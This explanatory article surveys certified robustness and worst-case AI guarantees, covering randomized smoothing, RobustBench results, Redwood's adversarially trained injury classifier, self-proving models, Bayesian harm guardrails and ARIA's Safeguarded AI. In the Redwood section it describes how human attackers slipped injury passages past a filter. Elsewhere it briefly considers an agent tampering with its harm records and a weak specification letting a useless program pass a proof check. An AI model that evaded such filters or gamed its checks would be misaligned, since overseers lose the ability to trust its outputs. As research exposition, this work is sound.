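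For the last step, suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f assigns a share p of the noisy copies to A. An attacker changes the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of copies by δ. Since f's answer on each copy is unknown, the proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that gives A a share p of the original cloud but loses the most votes for A after the shift. This classifier answers B where the shift increases the density of copies by the largest factor, which is farthest in the direction of δ. Its boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far side.

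Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is the probit scale. Since a share p of the original cloud lies on A's side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 length of the change, and A's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is more than half as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

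With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.2816 = 0.64. A change of length 0.3 can reduce A's share from 90% to 75% at worst, so A still wins. A change of length 0.64 could produce a tie. If there are more than two classes, the same formula works with every class other than A counted as B.

The proof holds for every f, so it requires no assumptions about the network, its training or the image. As in exponential weights, the only randomness is what the designer adds. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be improved without knowing more about f, because for any change longer than the radius, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

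In practice p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and replaced p with a lower confidence limit, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a given certificate is wrong. Using this limit also caps the radius at 3.8σ, because the limit is only about 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class.

### What smoothing costs

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described smoothing as the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet images. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large.

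| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1% accuracy, so even the last row is far above chance. But a larger radius requires more noise, which hides details the classifier needs. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a total length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius in the first row. The base network has to learn from noisy pictures, or it would misclassify most of the noisy copies.

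Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues certified only 500. At that rate, 50,000 pictures would take 64 days. A user who wants only the smoothed answer, without a radius, needs just 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the vote was too close to call for 12% of pictures, and the classifier abstained. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the radius, which may leave the vote almost tied and force the classifier to abstain even though the certificate is correct.

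### The two approaches on the same images

The smoothing results don't belong in the same table as RobustBench's main results, because smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius and the main results use an ℓ∞ limit. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. A smoothed classifier would therefore need a certified radius of at least 1.74 to cover the whole ℓ∞ set.

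Certificates for ℓ∞ limits usually come from tracking ranges through the network. If each input value may vary by 8 steps, simple arithmetic gives a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer. The ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how the units' values are related. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the tracked range is −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors add up over many layers, so designers keep certified networks small and train them to have narrow ranges.

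The table compares three networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, according to RobustBench in April 2026.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Proved robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% | None |
| Best measured (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | None |
| Certified (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The proof shows that the certified network's robust accuracy on the test images is at least 32.24%, whatever attacks are invented later, and existing attacks show that it is at most 32.64%. For the best measured network, we know only that robust accuracy is at most 73.71%. The measured network is still the better choice for most users, because a new attack would have to lower that figure by more than 41 percentage points to show that the certified network is more robust, and the measured network correctly classifies about twice as many unaltered images.

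The certified figure is old, and RobustBench concentrates on measured robustness, so later certified networks may well do better. The table doesn't show that the network with the best measured figure trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Without extra images, the best entry has a robust accuracy of about 58% and an ordinary accuracy of about 86%. The task also gets much harder with more categories. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 categories, the best measured robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, and the same network correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered pictures.

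### Changes outside the set

A certificate covers only the set of changes in its definition, and that set matches human judgement poorly. Making every value in an ImageNet picture one step brighter is an invisible change, but its ℓ2 length is 1.52, three times the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures. Turning the picture slightly, cropping it or photographing the same object from another angle changes it by far more. An attacker who can do any of these things has no reason to stay within the set. According to its early home page, RobustBench started with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits because researchers had studied them most, and it planned to add other kinds of change.

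A certificate for a new picture also doesn't show that the classifier's answer is right. A classifier that confidently mistakes a wolf for a dog may receive a large radius, and then no change to the picture within that radius will correct the mistake. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but calculating it requires labelled images.

### Worst cases without a formula

For an image classifier, the mathematical set is at least a proxy for what people want. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered the harder case of powerful AI systems. He argued that good average performance is not enough if a single failure could do irreversible damage. He was mainly concerned with "malign" failures, in which a system uses its abilities to do harm, rather than with incompetence. He discussed three kinds of technique, and assumed that an overseer more capable than the system can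 recognise a harmful output on sight.

His first proposal was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the system fail catastrophically. However, some failures will be too hard to find. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, a day of searching finds 16 failures and a year finds only 24, but many more may occur in the real world.

The second was transparency, which means examining a system's internal workings to predict when it would fail. Training makes a system capable only in the parts it uses during training, so Christiano expected a malign failure to depend on those parts, which people could study on ordinary training data. But he warned against repeatedly correcting the problems this reveals, because doing so might remove the failures people can understand and leave the rest.

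The third was verification, a proof that no input leads to bad behaviour. A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what counts as bad. "The label stays the same under every change of up to 8 steps" is a specification, but nobody knows how to write one for "does nothing catastrophic". Christiano admitted that this looked at first like an obstacle nobody could remove, and suggested ways around it:

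- A slow but reliable model of the overseer could serve as the specification for a fast system.
- People could build the overseer in stages, starting from a simple process that they trust, and verify each stage against the one before.
- Instead of proving that no real input causes a failure, one could give the adversary a larger and mathematically simpler set of moves and prove that it fails even then. Sum-of-squares certificates work in this way.

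One reader objected that most verification methods consult the specification very often and assume that doing so is fast and free, whereas a human overseer's judgements are expensive. The reader expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does. Christiano replied that it might not if the property is easy to satisfy and the system's main task is hard, and the reader accepted that the objection doesn't always hold. The objection is still serious for any property that only people can judge, because the suggestions replace a formula with a model of someone's judgement, which makes the proof only as reliable as that model.

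Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, carry out a modest version of the first suggestion. They take a reference model f₀ that experts already trust, such as a long-established score for the risk of a stroke, and look for the input on which a new model f differs from it most:

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C.

D measures the difference between the two models, and C contains every possible input, however improbable, including a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. If both models are decision trees, comparing each final branch of one with each final branch of the other gives an exact answer. Trees with 100 and 50 final branches need at most 5,000 comparisons. Wei and colleagues leave tailored methods for neural networks to future work. They treat a large difference only as a reason to investigate, because the new model may be correct where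 the old one was wrong.

Another way to make specification easier is to require less of the system. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour. Behaviour can be acceptable without being good, as long as people could be content with a system that always behaves acceptably and does well on average.

### The Redwood project

Christiano also proposed the experiment that Steinhardt and Shlegeris had in mind in 2021, in which Redwood Research wanted a language model to continue a story without any character ever being injured. Steinhardt expected full robustness to be impossible for language models with the techniques then available. He thought even a fairly restricted attacker would defeat any defence that kept good accuracy on ordinary test data. He had once tried and completely failed to build an image classifier that could withstand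 unrestricted changes. He still thought the project was worthwhile for what people would learn from it.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which one model proposed the next sentence of a story and a second model, the classifier, rejected the sentence if it estimated the probability of an injury to be above a threshold. Attackers could write any text, so there was no set Δ. No formula defined an injury, so paid workers judged each case.

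The classifier was trained on examples from three rounds of attacks. First, workers wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. Then a language model paraphrased these descriptions. Finally, workers used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The table gives the average time a worker needed to find a new failure.

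| Attacker | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Doubling the time is an improvement, but a small one compared with the goal. Going from 13 minutes to nine days would take ten doublings.

Ordinary testing couldn't detect even this improvement. Of 100,033 new story excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of these both before and after adversarial training. It missed so few mostly because it rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. This strict threshold also made it reject about a quarter of harmless excerpts. That did little damage, because the first model could propose another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. Ziegler and colleagues caution that such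 a strict threshold may not be practical in other tasks.

Steinhardt was right that the classifier would not become fully robust. Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) reported in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that, after publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury, below the threshold. Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, the longer search times overstate its robustness to other attacks.

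The project is weaker evidence for Steinhardt's broader claim that no available technique could have succeeded. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and failed to learn even the attack examples it was trained on. The workers mostly wrote examples with borderline injuries, so the training data included few blatant ones, and the team updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks. Ziegler concluded that different choices might have produced a better result, and that the team had not shown that the goal was unachievable.

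## Answers that come with a proof

Christiano's proposals would verify a whole system before anyone uses it, but checking one answer at a time can be much easier. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024, published in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to supply a proof with each answer. A short program called the verifier checks the proof. The paper gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score doesn't show whether this answer is right.

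### Completeness, soundness and verifiability

Let F(x) be the correct answer to question x. The model and the verifier interact as follows:

1. The model receives x and gives an answer y.
2. The verifier sends the model a query, and the model replies.
3. They repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The verifier accepts or rejects y.

A person writes the verifier for one kind of question and proves that it has two properties:

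- Completeness: there is an "honest prover" that, for every x, always gets the verifier to accept F(x).
- Soundness: for every x, every wrong answer y and every prover, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.

Soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code, as long as it can't predict the verifier's random queries. The probability s comes from those queries, so it involves no assumption about data. If s is 1/2, twenty repetitions with fresh queries reduce it to about one in a million.

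Both properties are worst-case guarantees. The model has only an average-case guarantee, called verifiability. For questions drawn from a distribution μ, the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least β. Since the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is right with probability at least β − s.

### A proof for the greatest common divisor

The experiments use the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model gives this answer and adds two integers, 1 and −1, as its proof. The verifier makes no queries, and checks two things:

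- 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.
- 53 divides both 212 and 159.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, so by the first check it divides 53. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 53, and by the second check 53 is itself a common divisor.

A false claim fails one of the checks whatever integers come with it. If the claim is 51, the second check fails. If the claim is 1, the second check succeeds but the first fails, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The soundness error s is therefore 0.

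Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Completeness rules out that verifier, but it requires only that some prover can succeed, and the user's model may not be that prover. The table shows why the average-case condition is also necessary.

| Verifier and model | Sound | Complete | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything, any model | Yes | No | 0% |
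| Accepts everything, any model | No | Yes | 100% |
| GCD verifier, model that never gives a valid proof | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| GCD verifier, best trained model | Yes | Yes | 96% |

### Why the worst-case half is attainable

The no-free-lunch theorems concern a learner that doesn't know the correct labelling. Here, the definition of a common divisor determines which answers are correct, and whoever writes the verifier can use that definition. The model still has to learn from examples, but the verifier's soundness doesn't depend on what the model learned.

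Checking an answer must also take less computation than finding it, or the verifier could work out the answer itself. The GCD verifier needs two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. The Euclidean algorithm, the usual way to find the GCD, needs up to 18 divisions for numbers below 10,000. The difference is small here but very large for some problems. Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, although the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time. In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover is also reasonably fast. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies this type of proof to AI safety.

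If a user's questions come from a different distribution than μ, verifiability may fall to zero, but soundness still holds, so the model produces rejected answers instead of unnoticed errors. The user can also measure the model's performance without labels. If a verifier with s = 0 accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, at least 700 are right, wherever the questions came from. A hospital can't evaluate a diagnostic model this way, because there is no easy and certain way to check a diagnosis.

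When s is above 0, users need to be careful about retrying after a rejection, which Amit and colleagues suggest as one option. With s = 0.01, a model that is always wrong has up to a 63% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within 100 attempts.

### Two ways to train the model

In Transcript Learning, the developer collects records of interactions that ended in acceptance and trains the model to reproduce the prover's side of them, token by token. An honest prover can generate these records if it is fast enough. Otherwise, the developer may be able to start from a solution and construct a problem to fit it. For example, instead of factoring p − 1 for a large prime p, which is hard, the developer can multiply some primes, add 1, and test whether the result is prime, as with 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211. But a model trained on such problems may learn patterns specific to the procedure that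 generated them.

This training increases the probability that the model matches the recorded proof exactly. An exact match isn't necessary, since 4 and −5 would also prove that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. The probability of a match is therefore a lower bound on verifiability. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning reaches any attainable level of verifiability, using a number of samples that grows with the square of the proof's length. Their result assumes that the probability of a match is a concave function of the model's parameters, which isn't true of neural networks in general.

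Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no recorded proofs. The model writes its own answers and proofs, the developer runs the verifier on them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The model must already succeed some of the time, because it learns nothing from rejected attempts. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind Zhu and colleagues' bounds, as an implementation of this idea. However, many of the checkers used in that method compare the model's answer with a stored correct one. These checkers can provide rewards during training but can't verify the answer to a new question.

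The experiments used a small language model with 6.3 million parameters, pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and 1,000 test pairs that were not in the training data.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

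(The paper isn't consistent about the third row. It also gives a final figure of 79.3%, and its figures for the starting point range from 40% to 60.3%.)

With plain Transcript Learning, the model answered 38.5% of questions correctly but without a valid proof, so a user who relies on the verifier would have to discard those answers. Adding the first few steps of the Euclidean algorithm to the training records reduced this share to 2.6%. The model also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the records included, so it didn't merely copy the steps. Training with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

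The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but this task doesn't need a model because the Euclidean algorithm always gives the right answer. Each new task also requires its own verifier and, with the current methods, its own model.

### Moving the assumptions into a model of the world

Whether an action will cause harm depends on facts outside the computer, so a definition can't settle it. In 2021 Dalrymple conceded that weakening statistical assumptions was harder than running benchmarks. In 2024 Dalrymple and many co-authors set out a programme called "guaranteed safe AI". *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes its three components: a world model that predicts the results of actions, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks an action or policy against the specification.

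A water tank is a simple example. In the world model, at most 10 litres a minute flow in, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. A controller opens a drain that removes 15 litres a minute whenever the tank has room for only 50 more litres. It is easy to prove that this controller meets the specification. If a storm brings in 30 litres a minute, the tank overflows about three minutes after the drain opens, even though the proof is correct. A controller that never closes the drain also meets the specification, but it leaves the town without water. The guarantee can fail because the world model is wrong, or be trivial because the specification is too weak.

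### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues address the first problem by replacing the single world model with a list of theories. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as data arrive. They aim to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues bound the risk of an action by the highest prediction among theories that are still plausible. Averaging over the theories can understate the risk badly. If nine equally plausible theories put the risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the average is 9.9%, which is far too low if the tenth is true. The highest prediction on the whole list is a safe bound, but almost any action looks dangerous under some far-fetched theory.

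To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by posterior probability and choose a small number α. A theory stays in the plausible set S if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) its prior probability and δ the permitted chance of failure. If α is less than δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

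P(harm under τ*) ≤ max over τ in S of P(harm under τ),

for every action and at every time.

The proof depends on how low w, the posterior probability of the true theory τ*, can fall. Before any data, 1/w is 1/P(τ*). After an observation z, it is M(z) / (P(τ*)P*(z)), where P*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and M(z) is the prior-weighted average probability of z over all theories. The expected value of 1/w is the sum of this ratio times P*(z) over z. The P*(z) cancels and the M(z) sum to 1, so the expected value is at most 1/P(τ*). The same argument applies at each later step, so 1/w never rises on average.

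If a positive quantity never rises on average, it has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, w never falls below δP(τ*), which is more than α. A combined probability cannot exceed 1, so the true theory stays in S, and the maximum over S is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

The data don't have to be independent, stationary or mixing, and they can depend on the agent's own actions. But the list of theories must be countable and must include the true theory with positive prior probability, which is a form of realizability. The user also needs a lower bound on that probability to choose α.

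If the data are i.i.d. and no two theories are identical, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. From then on, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does, because its product is at least as large and its posterior probability is no higher. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed to reach that point, so a user can't tell whether the bound holds yet.

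### The cost of caution

A guardrail that blocks every action is safe, and one based on this bound blocks nearly every action when the true theory has a low prior probability. If priors depend on description length and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, P(τ*) is about 10^−301. For δ = 5%, α must then be below about 5 × 10^−303, so S keeps nearly every theory that the data haven't ruled out. More data can eliminate theories that make bad predictions about the data, but not a theory that matches the truth on everything seen so far and predicts disaster from an action nobody has tried.

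Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds. Each option has up to ten features, and its average reward is how many of them are on a hidden list. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. The 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at first, so a guarantee with δ = 5% requires α below 0.00005.

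With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages over the theories. For any α above 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound was still above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but at large α this was mainly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

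### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. They prove no limit on how much the bound overestimates harm, so their theory has no counterpart to the verifiability of Self-Proving models. They suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

Specification is harder here than for image classifiers because "harm" has no formula. They reply that the developer can state the specification in ordinary language and treat its possible meanings as further uncertainty, so that a cautious guardrail respects every plausible reading. This requires data that are informative about harm, and they leave how to produce such data to future work.

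An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. For small α, both theories are likely to stay in S, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

The computing problem is more serious. Nobody can calculate exact posterior probabilities over theories rich enough to describe the world, or search all such theories for the most alarming plausible one. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate both steps, and point to recent successes with similar methods. But the theorem holds for exact posteriors. A guardrail built on a neural network could have the weaknesses of other neural networks, and an agent that searches for high-reward actions may find those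 whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. ARIA claimed in an early description that existing safety techniques "can't be relied upon empirically to ensure safety". The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

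The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor, Ammann, reports that £18 million moved from that part to software tools for writing and checking proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

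According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much human effort for large systems, and ARIA hopes that AI will do most of that work.

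Cybersecurity suits this approach for the same reasons the GCD does. A program's code is a mathematical object, a proof can be hard to find but easy to check, and the checker can be small enough for people to trust. To extend the method to neural networks that control machinery, the plan is to have AI search for certificates. One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls over time, which shows that the system will settle down. A certificate takes much less computation to check than to find, but it applies to the equations in the world model, and the real machine may behave differently.

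Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true for a fixed specification, but a useless program can satisfy a weak one. If the specification only requires a sorting program to produce a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Ammann accepts that as proofs become larger, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme builds tools to help people examine them. The tools would look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and monitor whether observations still fit the world model once a system is running.

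ARIA also pays for attacks on the verified systems. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a call for further projects that opened in September 2026 requires teams to work in eight-week cycles, with a central group of testers trying to break each system. If the proofs are correct, any successful attack must exploit something the specification or assumptions left out.
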